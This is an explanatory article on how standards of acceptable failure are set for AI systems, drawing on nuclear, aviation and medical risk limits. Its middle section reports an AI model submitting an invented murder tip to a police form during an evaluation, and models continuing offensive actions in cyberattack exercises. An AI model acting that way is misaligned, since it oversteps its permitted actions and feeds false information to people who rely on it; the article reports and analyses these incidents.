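# Acceptable failure in AI systems: the competing standards and how they are agreed

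## What it means for a failure or a risk to be acceptable

The problem of acceptable failure in the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is to decide which of an AI system's errors people should tolerate, how often, and who should bear the harm. AI systems read medical scans, brake cars and screen loan applications, and all of them sometimes fail, in the broad sense of not doing what they were supposed to do. Developers can make failures rarer but have not found a way to eliminate them, so whoever deploys such a system has accepted some failures, openly or by default. Nuclear engineers and aircraft certifiers faced the same problem long before AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from fields like theirs.

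### The vocabulary of risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission issue the guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the danger, how often the dangerous event happens, and what chance they have of avoiding or limiting the damage. For an AI that reads scans, these correspond to how many patients with tumours it screens, how many of the tumours it misses, and whether a doctor or a later scan catches the mistake in time. The severity is the harm that a late diagnosis does to the patient.

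Everyday speech blurs the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), written for the public by Britain's regulator of industrial hazards, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a steeplechaser heading for a high fence. Spectators who call the jump risky mostly mean that a fall would be nasty, and few are estimating how likely it is.

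Residual risk is the risk that remains after precautions have been taken. Guide 51 assumes that every product has some, and defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A product that is safe by this definition can still hurt somebody. Guide 51 treats the popular meaning of "safe" as misleading and advises against using the word where it adds nothing. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

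Neither this definition nor the older wording in ISO/IEC (1990), "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", specifies which risks are tolerable, and nobody can call a product safe until somebody has settled that. The 2014 guide describes tolerable risk only as the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and lists considerations that can easily conflict, such as cost-effectiveness and the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. Fearnley and Habli (2025) say more bluntly in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists, that the criteria vary by industry and application, and that settling them takes value judgements.

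Their paper also shows that the definition of harm is no longer fixed. Safety engineers traditionally counted death, bodily injury, severe psychological injury, and damage to property and the environment. Writers on AI now use "safety" to mean protection against injustice to whole communities, threats to humanity's existence, and milder damage to mental wellbeing. How risky a chatbot is therefore depends partly on which of these harms people agree to count.

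Guide 51 treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but HSE usefully distinguished them. In HSE's strict sense, an acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take "pretty well as it is". To tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and to keep reviewing it and reducing it where possible. Most errors of a useful AI system are candidates for toleration in this sense, even though the usual phrase is "acceptable failure". A hospital might well keep a system that misses some tumours because it finds so many others, but it should keep reviewing the misses. ISO/IEC also call for reviewing the tolerable level whenever new technology or knowledge makes a further reduction affordable, which should happen often in AI.

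### Acceptance and acceptability

HSE wrote its document on the view that the people who have to bear a risk should make the final judgement about whether it is tolerable, with the best technical advice available, rather than experts alone. It does not follow that any risk people put up with is acceptable, though Guide 51 can be read that way because it defines tolerable risk as risk that society accepts.

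Taebi (2016), a philosopher of technology, argues in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* that it is a mistake to infer that a technology is ethically acceptable from the fact that people accept it. Social acceptance is the fact that a community accepts a technology, or merely tolerates it. Ethical acceptability is a judgement people reach by thinking through the moral issues the technology raises. A community can therefore accept a technology that is ethically unacceptable, and Taebi retells a case from Louisiana in which this seems to have happened. A company asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they apparently did. The company had not told them that the facility would enrich uranium and carry radiological risks, or given them any figures for those risks. It had also consulted communities some distance away and passed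 over the ones closest to the proposed sites.

Even when people understand a risk, their acceptance may not show that it is acceptable. Payment to a community that hosts a dangerous plant may be fair compensation for an unequal burden, or it may be closer to a bribe. A poor country may agree to store a rich country's nuclear waste because it has little economic or political power to refuse. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci et al., 2026) applies Taebi's distinction to autonomous robots and adds that people may accept a technology because they have no realistic alternative. Much everyday use of AI looks like this. A patient whose only nearby hospital has an AI read every scan, and who has never seen its error rate, will probably not complain, but that is very little evidence that the risk is acceptable.

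Taebi criticizes ethicists who decide what is acceptable without asking anyone almost as strongly. People have a moral right to know about and consent to risks that others impose on them, and they often understand their own situation better than a visiting analyst does. But consent cannot mean that each person has a veto, or no large engineering project would go ahead. What people say they accept is therefore evidence about whether a risk is acceptable, and how much weight it deserves depends partly on how they came to say it.

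### Where "how safe is safe enough?" comes from

The familiar form of the question comes from American nuclear power. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 study for Congress, which estimated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency in charge, put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody knew the real figure or ever would.

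For some years, engineers could argue that even the worst reactor accident would do no harm outside the plant, because containment was supposed to keep the radioactivity in whatever happened inside the reactor. Then in 1966, experts reviewing two large new reactors recognised that a melting core might breach the containment building. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that the industry now had to say that a severe accident was possible, but so improbable that reactors still counted as safe. This definition of safety requires someone to decide how improbable a severe accident must be.

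In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project, proposed comparing the risks and benefits of many technologies. He would use historical records of accidents and disease to infer what risks society accepted in practice. He wrote that this would help answer the seemingly simple question "How safe is safe enough?" By his calculations nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology, and he expected such figures to persuade the public.

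The paper's figures did not convince Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford biologist who discussed the paper in a newspaper column in January 1970. He thought the data were shaky. He also thought the figures left out how much control people have over a risk, which may differ even when the death rate is the same. He could bring his own risk from household electricity below the average by paying extra for safe wiring and looking after his appliances. To escape a nuclear accident he would have to move, and he wrote, "I am not sure where I could emigrate."

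Starr's method has since been criticized, but Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, defend his view that in a democracy, technologists should only measure a risk, and society's decision-makers should decide how much of it to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that society's decision-makers have not made that decision for AI, and that AI companies have set their own tolerances instead.

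### Why systems that learn from data bring the question back

Ordinary software has mostly not had to meet a numerical limit on how often it may fail. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that civil aviation sets such limits for hardware but not for software. Programmers instead follow a process for finding and correcting mistakes, which is stricter where the consequences are worse. The aim is a program that does what its design calls for, so the process works when there is a design to check the program against.

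A machine-learning model comes about differently. Developers feed a learning algorithm many examples, such as scans with the diagnosis attached, and the algorithm constructs a rule, *f*, that turns any scan into an answer. Presumably there is also a true rule, *g*, that would give the right answer every time. Usually nobody knows *g*, and if somebody could write it down there would be little reason to learn *f* from examples. So the model may do well on all the scans that it learnt from and still be wrong about some of the next ones. Pai treats every wrong answer as a failure and defines the probability of failure as

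P(failure) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

where Pr(x) is the probability that input x turns up, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. In words: go through every possible input and add up the probabilities of the ones that the model gets wrong.

Once trained, a model of this kind is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same scan, right or wrong. The only element of chance is which scans arrive. Running a misread scan through the model again will not help the patient, and a second hospital with a different mix of patients can get a different failure rate from the same model. Nobody can compute the formula's sum exactly, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible scan, so testers estimate it from a sample or put a bound on it.

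Pai expects aviation rules to require numerical targets for learned components, as well as a careful process. Software engineers would then be in roughly the position reactor engineers were in after 1966. They would have to argue that a system is rarely wrong instead of aiming to make it correct.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable. In the best-known American guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organisations to compare residual risk with a stated tolerance. As van Lier and colleagues point out, neither text specifies what counts as acceptable, and NIST deliberately leaves that to organisations, regulators and individual industries. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, looked at the rules in Europe, China and the United States and found no major framework that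 puts a number on acceptable risk. They want a public authority to choose the number, because the choice is a value judgement, and they want engineers to test whether a system meets it.

Even if each hazard had a number, somebody would still have to combine the separate risks into one judgment about the whole system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the methods for doing this as underdeveloped for the most capable general-purpose models.

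### An invented example: 80 missed cancers

Suppose, for example, that a hospital takes 100,000 scans a year, and 1,000 of them show cancer. Human readers and an AI both read all the scans, and the hospital later learns which patients had cancer. The human readers missed 100 of the cancers, and the AI missed 80.

| | AI finds the cancer | AI misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers find it | 870 | 30 | 900 |
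| Human readers miss it | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Both missed the same 50. If the hospital replaces its readers with the AI, 50 patients whose cancer a human would have missed now get a diagnosis, and 30 patients whose cancer a human would have caught do not. That is 20 fewer misses a year. (The table leaves out false alarms among the 99,000 healthy scans, which could change the picture a good deal.)

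The table doesn't give enough information to decide whether the 80 misses are acceptable. They are 8% of the cancers, which sounds bad, and 0.08% of the scans, which sounds like almost nothing. The count doesn't show whether the missed tumours are found three months later with little harm or too late to treat. It also doesn't identify the 30 patients whose cancers the human readers would have caught but the AI misses. They might be a random handful, or nearly all of them might belong to one group that the training examples left out. The hospital could also keep its human readers alongside the AI and follow up every scan that either of them flagged. It would then miss only 50 cancers, but it would have to pay for both and follow up more false alarms.

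People who have thought about acceptable failure would judge this case by different standards. Some would fix a maximum miss rate in advance; if it were one cancer in twenty, both the AI and the human readers would fail. Others would compare costs with benefits, and call the 80 misses acceptable only if preventing more of them would cost more than it is worth. Those who care most about fairness would want to know who the 30 are, and whether anyone could justify the change to them. Many people would see the human record as the obvious test, which the AI passes because 80 is less than 100, though it matters a great deal which humans are chosen for the comparison. Some hold that certain failures are unacceptable whatever the benefits. A single missed tumour is probably not one of those, but a fault that made every hospital using the same AI miss the same kind of tumour for years, unnoticed,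 might be.

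## How an AI failure differs from a software bug and from misuse

When software causes harm, people usually blame the programmer for a bug or the user for misuse. Most of the 80 cancers that the hospital's AI misses in a year fit neither explanation. No programmer made a mistake that somebody could now correct, and the doctors used the system as its maker intended. Failures like these need a standard of acceptability most, because nobody can simply repair or forbid them.

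### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The usual reference is Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and colleagues (2004), *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is a flaw, such as a wrong line of code. An error is an incorrect state inside the system, which appears when something activates the flaw. A failure is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service.

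Suppose a programmer writes a line of code that wrongly darkens the images from one make of scanner. The line does no harm until the hospital buys such a scanner. Then the computer's memory holds images that are too dark, which is an error, and sooner or later the AI reports a clear scan for a patient who has a tumour, which is a failure. If another part of the program detects and corrects the dark images, the error never becomes a failure. Engineers can therefore prevent the failure by removing the flaw or by correcting the errors it causes before they affect the system's output.

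*A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) describes how the failure of one system can act as a fault in any system that depends on it. For example, an AI's wrong report puts a wrong entry in a patient's record, and the hospital then fails to treat her.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses these words differently. It follows an international software engineering vocabulary that more or less swaps the first two terms, so an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is how that error shows up in the software. Readers of incident reports therefore need to know which vocabulary the writer is using. In both vocabularies, failure comes last and depends on what the system was supposed to do.

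People check a traditional program's specification to decide whether it has failed. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure* defines a specification as an agreed description of how the system should respond to any input from any starting state, and how quickly. A description this complete is hard to write for a system that learns from data.

### When the code runs exactly as written

A full specification for the scan reader would give the right answer for every possible scan, so it would be equivalent to the true rule *g*, which nobody knows. The developers can specify many other requirements, such as the image format and the time limit, but the program can meet all of them and still miss a tumour. It does so even though every multiplication is correct and the result is exactly what the learned rule gives for that scan.

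The fault in such a case is hard to locate. The training examples may have included too few tumours of that kind, or the developers may have stopped training too early. The miss may also result from a cut-off the developers chose. Many models of this kind produce a score, and the system raises an alarm only when the score is above the cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms. A tumour that scores just under the cut-off is missed because of that choice, and searching the code will not turn up a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sensibly defines a fault as only a *candidate* cause of an error.

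One solution is to specify an error rate. If the contract allows the system to miss at most 10% of cancers, an AI that misses 80 of 1,000, or 8%, complies. But no single miss then breaks the specification, and it would be odd to tell a patient with a missed tumour that nothing failed. Pai's formula counts each wrong answer as a failure, while the software vocabulary allows a failure to mean performance outside specified limits. Both definitions are reasonable, but the first applies to single answers and the second can apply to overall performance, so a maker can stop counting the 80 misses as failures by switching to the second.

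Avizienis and colleagues say a service can fail because it does not comply with the specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Later summaries often omit the second kind of failure. For example, *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) defines failure only as an observable departure from the specification. Many AI failures are of the second kind, and identifying them requires somebody to judge what the system was for.

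Carmakers have a standard for roughly this situation, ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken but a function is inadequate as designed, either because the specification left something out or because the technology has limits. For example, a working camera may not pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working.

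The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with the hazardous situations they know about. They also have to search for unknown ones, through simulation and road testing, until they can argue that few enough remain. This process cannot show that none remain, so developers have to set criteria in advance for how much remaining risk they will accept.

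In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although people do this every day. A programmer checking the code against that design might have found no errors.

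AI agents, in which a language model takes actions such as running programs or visiting websites, are harder still to specify. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* writes the specification of a task as

S = (G, I, 𝒜, B)

where G is the goal, I the conditions that must hold along the way, 𝒜 the actions the agent may take, and B its budget of resources. An agent completes the task if the goal holds at the end. It completes the task in compliance with policy only if it also kept to the actions in 𝒜 and respected every condition in I where it applied. An agent that sends a badly formed request to another program and then corrects it has recovered from an error. An agent that discloses something without authorization has failed, even if its final answer is right.

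This improves on judging an agent by its final answer. But somebody has to write I and 𝒜 beforehand, and an agent on the open internet can break rules that nobody thought to write. A maker could tell the agent to stop whenever it is in doubt, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that stopping can preserve safety while keeping the agent from completing the task.

### Misuse, and misuse the maker should expect

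Misuse means using a working system for a harmful purpose, such as getting a chatbot to write letters for a fraud, or for a purpose it was not meant to serve, such as relying on a shopping assistant for medical advice. A person who relies on the shopping assistant in this way probably does not know they are misusing it.

Safety standards use the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse to stop makers from escaping responsibility by defining a product's intended use narrowly in the manual. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children and elderly people. The EU's AI Act has a similar definition that also covers interaction with other AI systems, and its duty on residual risk extends to this kind of misuse. Makers have to include such misuse when they assess a product's risks, and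 reduce those risks through design where they can before relying on warnings.

Suppose the manual for the scan reader requires a doctor to look at every image. After a few months of correct results, a tired doctor starts approving whatever the AI marks as clear. This is misuse according to the manual, but busy people can be expected to do it, so the maker should have planned for it, perhaps by mixing in test scans with known tumours to check that the doctor is still looking.

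The human operator in Uber's car was supposed to watch the road but was looking at her phone. Investigators said the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its lack of protection against the complacency that automation tends to produce. Uber was responsible for relying on her attention, but she was still responsible for her own actions.

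The idea of foreseeable misuse works less well for general-purpose AI. The maker of a drill can list the foolish things people do with drills, but a chatbot with many millions of users will receive nearly every request a person could think of, so almost all misuse of it is literally foreseeable. Whether the maker foresaw a use therefore settles very little, and people argue instead about whether the maker could have done anything about the misuse without making the chatbot useless for everyone else.

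### Three questions to ask about a failure

To tell an AI failure from a bug or misuse, it helps to ask which norm the system broke, who set it, and whether the maker could have met it. A bug breaks the maker's own specification, which the maker could have met. In pure misuse, the user breaks a norm, and the system may break none. Cases are harder to classify when the system breaks a norm set by someone other than the maker, and the maker could have met it only in part or by giving something else up.

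**A crash from a coding mistake.** A programmer treats a speed in miles per hour as kilometres per hour, so the car underestimates its speed, brakes too late and crashes. The car has broken both its maker's specification and the traffic rules that the specification was meant to satisfy. The maker could have met both, and correcting the line of code will prevent the same crash from happening again. Hardly anyone would defend the mistake as acceptable, though people can still argue about how much testing the maker should have done before selling the car.

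When an AI misses a cancer, the relevant norm is that a reader should find a tumour that the scan shows. This norm comes more from medicine and patients' expectations than from the maker. Whether the maker could have met it depends on the patient. Human readers also missed 50 of the 80 cancers that the AI missed, and some of those tumours may have been invisible to any reader. Human readers found the other 30, so the scans did show signs of them. The maker could perhaps have caught some of these 30 by lowering the cut-off for flagging a scan, but that would have caused more false alarms. The question then becomes whether finding those cancers would have justified the extra false alarms.

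*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software worked as a forecast of cost but broke a different norm, that help should go to those who need it most, which the hospitals presumably held and the public certainly would. A test of accuracy alone would not have found this failure. The maker could have come much closer to meeting the norm, since the study found that predicting a combination of health and cost instead removed most of the bias.

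Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email that impersonates a bank. The law against fraud binds the user, and if the chatbot refuses, the user has attempted misuse but the chatbot has not failed. If it complies, it has probably also broken its maker's rules, and the maker could reasonably have prevented this because the request was so plainly fraudulent. If the user instead asks only for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, then sends it to people who owe nothing, the chatbot cannot tell the request from thousands of honest ones. The harm may be just as great, but it would be hard to call the chatbot's part in it a failure.

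On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page described the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police.

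The model did not clearly break its written instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article that quotes the company's account of the incident, reports that Anthropic had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions." One could call a false murder tip destructive, but that takes some interpretation. In the notation for agents, the model achieved the goal G and arguably stayed within the permitted actions 𝒜. It broke the condition that one does not give the police invented evidence. That condition belonged in I, but apparently nobody had put it there.

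Everyone involved still treats the episode as a failure. One category in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". The norm behind that "should" comes from the public and the law and is much older than language models. In this case, the specification failed to describe what people wanted.

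Anthropic could almost certainly have met the norm in this incident, so the tip should not be classed as an error that engineering cannot prevent. A sentence about forms might have been enough, as might running the exercise on saved copies of webpages. Anthropic has since built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases it described, and it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. The next unwritten rule may be harder to anticipate, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that training alone is not yet sufficient.

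The company also failed in a way that had little to do with the model. It did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in the second week of October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable" and said that companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Anthropic interprets the model's behavior as producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. That distinction matters for finding the cause, but would matter much less to a detective who had spent a week on the lead.

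A gap in the instructions and a flaw in the model can both contribute to an incident like this, and an experiment can help separate them. When Anthropic assessed earlier incidents from cyberattack exercises carried out by Claude models, it edited a transcript to make it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so at least part of the fault lay in the model. Repeating the Philadelphia run with an added line saying that real detectives read the form would show how much of the blame belongs to the instructions.

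### Whether misalignment has to be made acceptable

An AI system is misaligned when what it does, or the goals it pursues, conflict with human values. The false tip is a small example. Van Lier and colleagues argue that developers will never eliminate misalignment and should instead work out when it is acceptable. They are writing about robots that keep learning after people start to use them, and their argument goes roughly like this:

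1. Designers cannot foresee everything such a robot will learn or every place where people will use it, so they try to align it with human values, in the hope that it will behave acceptably in situations nobody planned for.
2. To do so they must either build a machine that is itself a moral agent or give the machine a set of values, with rules for ranking them.
3. Building a moral agent is not realistic. It may require something like consciousness, of which there is no agreed account, and the agent's values might still differ from ours.
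4. Any set of values will be imperfect. Somebody has to choose it without consulting everyone, a short list leaves too much open to interpretation and a long one contains conflicts, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode all the exceptions.
5. Full alignment is therefore impossible, and incidents of misalignment will keep occurring.
6. Coming as close as possible is not enough, because even a closely aligned robot may learn something unacceptable.
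7. Developers should therefore aim to make the misalignment that remains acceptable.

The fourth step does not fully support the fifth. The claim that engineers may fail to encode human values is a prediction, and it could turn out to be wrong. The point about who chooses the values is stronger, because people disagree, and whatever a robot does in a disputed case will be misaligned by someone's standards. Still, the argument does not depend on impossibility. It needs only the claim that nobody can currently guarantee that a robot will never misbehave, which is hard to dispute.

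Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions for accepting the risk that remains after precautions: the risk must be limited, it must be justified, and the assessment must remain open to revision.

A risk is *limited* when there are credible bounds on the harm the system can do. To establish this, one has to consider how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, what resources the system can use, and whether many small harms could add up to a large one, as well as probability and severity. Under this condition, a frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair, but a catastrophic failure is not acceptable just because it is unlikely.

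A risk is *justified* when the people who create it can defend it in public, including to those who bear it. Even a small risk can be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or on vulnerable users. Whether a risk is justified depends on who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation.

The assessment is *modifiable* when people can revise it as circumstances change. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that was safe until hotter summers made it burn children. Revising a decision requires someone to notice the problem, which took Anthropic 72 days, and an alternative to return to. A hospital that has dismissed its human readers cannot easily return to them when the AI's record gets worse.

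To meet these conditions, van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages, first in organisations such as museums and hospitals, where several people can watch and stop them, and only later in private homes. They compare robots to dogs, whose behaviour is unpredictable but stays within fairly predictable limits because their bodies and habits restrict what they can do. They leave open whether the scheme suits language models, and the comparison with dogs probably doesn't carry over well. People can see that a robot on wheels will not climb a ladder, but they can't tell from a chatbot's appearance which police forms it can reach. For software, the limits would have to come from the access its operators allow.

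The last step in the list is the weakest. Even if nobody can eliminate a risk, it does not follow that anybody must make it acceptable, because people can choose not to use the system. A town that cannot build a playground where children never fall can decide not to build one. The conclusion requires an added premise, either that the robots will be used anyway or that their benefits are worth having, and either premise would need its own argument.

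Van Lier and colleagues partly grant this. They write that misalignment is not acceptable simply because it is inevitable, and they list non-deployment as one response when a risk cannot credibly be limited. The experts who review a proposed use may also reject it. Their conclusion is therefore best read as saying that if people are to use such robots, the remaining risk has to meet the three conditions. Even so, their procedure leans towards eventual use, because developers can rework a rejected robot and submit it for another review, and a company that has paid for all this will keep pressing for approval.

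Not deploying a system also has drawbacks, some much more serious than others. If the hospital turns down the AI, it avoids the 30 new misses, but the 50 other patients whom the AI would have helped lose that help. If a family turns down a household robot, the family mostly goes on doing its own chores. The robot's maker should therefore have to show much more before anyone accepts the robot's failures, unless, for example, the family includes a disabled person who could not otherwise live at home.

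## Numerical limits on how often a system may fail

The simplest way to decide whether failures are acceptable is to set a maximum rate in advance and reject any system that exceeds it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades, and people who want numerical limits for AI usually start from theirs.

### The limits in aviation and nuclear power

The most famous limit is one in a billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives it to makers of large aircraft in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which grades failures by what they do to the people on board:

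| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The figure came from fairly rough arithmetic by British regulators. When they were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they allowed a total of one per 10 million flight-hours for such faults. Checking the total for every aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions (ways for its systems to fail that could destroy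 it) and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight-hours. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and reaches the same limit by adding that safety ought to improve.

To be approved, an aircraft must meet the numerical limit, and the FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. The FAA can reject a design whose calculated failure rate is within the limit if experience suggests that the failure could happen anyway.

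British nuclear regulation sets two limits on a member of the public's risk of death. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the risk is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which is a rule about cost. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) reports that this rule matters more in British practice than the numerical limits do. American regulators rely more on numbers. Operators must keep the probability of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million.

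### Individual and societal risk

HSE wrote its 1988 document because the public inquiry into a reactor at Sizewell, England, had asked for guidelines on both "individual and social risk". Individual risk is the probability that a particular person will die, usually within a year. Societal risk is how often accidents kill many people at once.

Two hypothetical fleets of self-driving cars each have a million regular passengers. The first has ten fatal crashes a year, each killing one passenger. The second almost never crashes, but every year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a faulty software update will kill 1,000 passengers in a day. Both fleets average ten deaths a year, and each passenger's risk of death is 1 in 100,000 a year, so either both fleets meet a limit on individual risk or neither does.

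Engineers can distinguish the two fleets with a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. For each number N, it shows F(N), the average number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. For the first fleet, F(1) is 10 and F(2) is zero. For the second, F(N) is 0.01 for every N from 1 to 1,000.

The regulator then draws a line that the curve must not cross. If the line is F(N) = 10/N, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare, and both fleets just pass. If it is F(N) = 10/N², the second fleet is allowed a 1,000-death accident only once in 100,000 years, and it exceeds that limit by a factor of 1,000. A regulator who draws the steeper line treats a thousand deaths in one accident as worse than the same number spread over separate accidents. That is defensible, since a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy trust, but each victim loses as much either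 way. The choice matters a good deal for AI, because thousands of copies of one model can all have the same fault.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets higher radiation dose levels for rarer faults. For a person outside a nuclear site, the level is 1 millisievert for faults expected more than once in 1,000 years, 10 millisieverts for faults expected between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for anything rarer.

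### What the limit counts

The hospital AI misses 8% of the cancers, which is 0.08% of the scans. It therefore meets a limit of one miss in a thousand if the hospital counts scans, but exceeds it by a factor of 80 if the hospital counts cancers. Both figures are correct, since a patient who doesn't know whether she is ill has a 0.08% chance of leaving with a missed cancer, and a patient who has cancer has an 8% chance. But the figure per scan is a poor test of the AI. A program that reported every scan as clear would be wrong only 1% of the time, and the hospital could halve the AI's miss rate per scan by screening another 100,000 healthy people.

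Limits from different industries are also hard to compare because their units differ. A year has 8,760 hours, so one in a billion per flight-hour is about 1 in 114,000 per year of continuous flight. That is about 11 times stricter than 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, although the unconverted figures differ by a factor of 100,000. The aviation limit applies to each catastrophic condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred of them would be allowed a total risk of about 1 in 1,100 per year of continuous flight. Even after conversion, the aviation limit covers the loss of an aircraft full of people, while the plant limit covers the death of a member of the public.

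The rules for rocket launches show how much the scope of a limit can matter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, used to allow at most 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards, namely debris, toxic gas and blast. In *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), it replaced these with a single limit of 100 per million for all three together, only slightly more than the old combined total of 90. But a launch with 60 expected casualties per million from debris, and none from gas or blast, would have failed the old rule and passes the new one.

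The expected number of casualties is also the same for a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one person and a one-in-a-million chance of hurting a hundred. The current regulation, eCFR's *Safety criteria*, therefore sets other limits. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million risk from a launch, and operators must separately protect against events with severe consequences. One way is to show that the expected number of casualties would be no more than 0.001 even if a foreseeable failure happened.

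A rocket that reaches orbit gets one risk allowance of 1 in 10,000 for the launch and another for the re-entry. Some flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, stopped just short of orbit, so they had to fit both phases into one allowance. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) lifted that requirement and applied the limit to specified phases of the flight instead.

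Anyone who proposes a failure limit of "one in a billion" for AI has to specify what is being counted. If a chatbot answers a billion questions a day, one failure per billion answers amounts to one failure a day.

### Proving a limit by testing

Suppose testers run a system *n* times and it never fails. If its true probability of failure is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want the largest *p* that would still give them a clean record 5% of the time:

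(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If testers run a system *n* times without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3 in *n*. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if there is one failure. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, they need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

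Only scans that show cancer can be used to measure the miss rate. The hospital sees 1,000 of these a year, so it would need three years without a miss to show that the AI misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Looser limits are much easier to check. With 80 misses in 1,000 cancers, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%. A smaller hospital with 8 misses in 100 has the same 8% miss rate on record, but the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so it cannot yet show that the AI meets a 10% limit.

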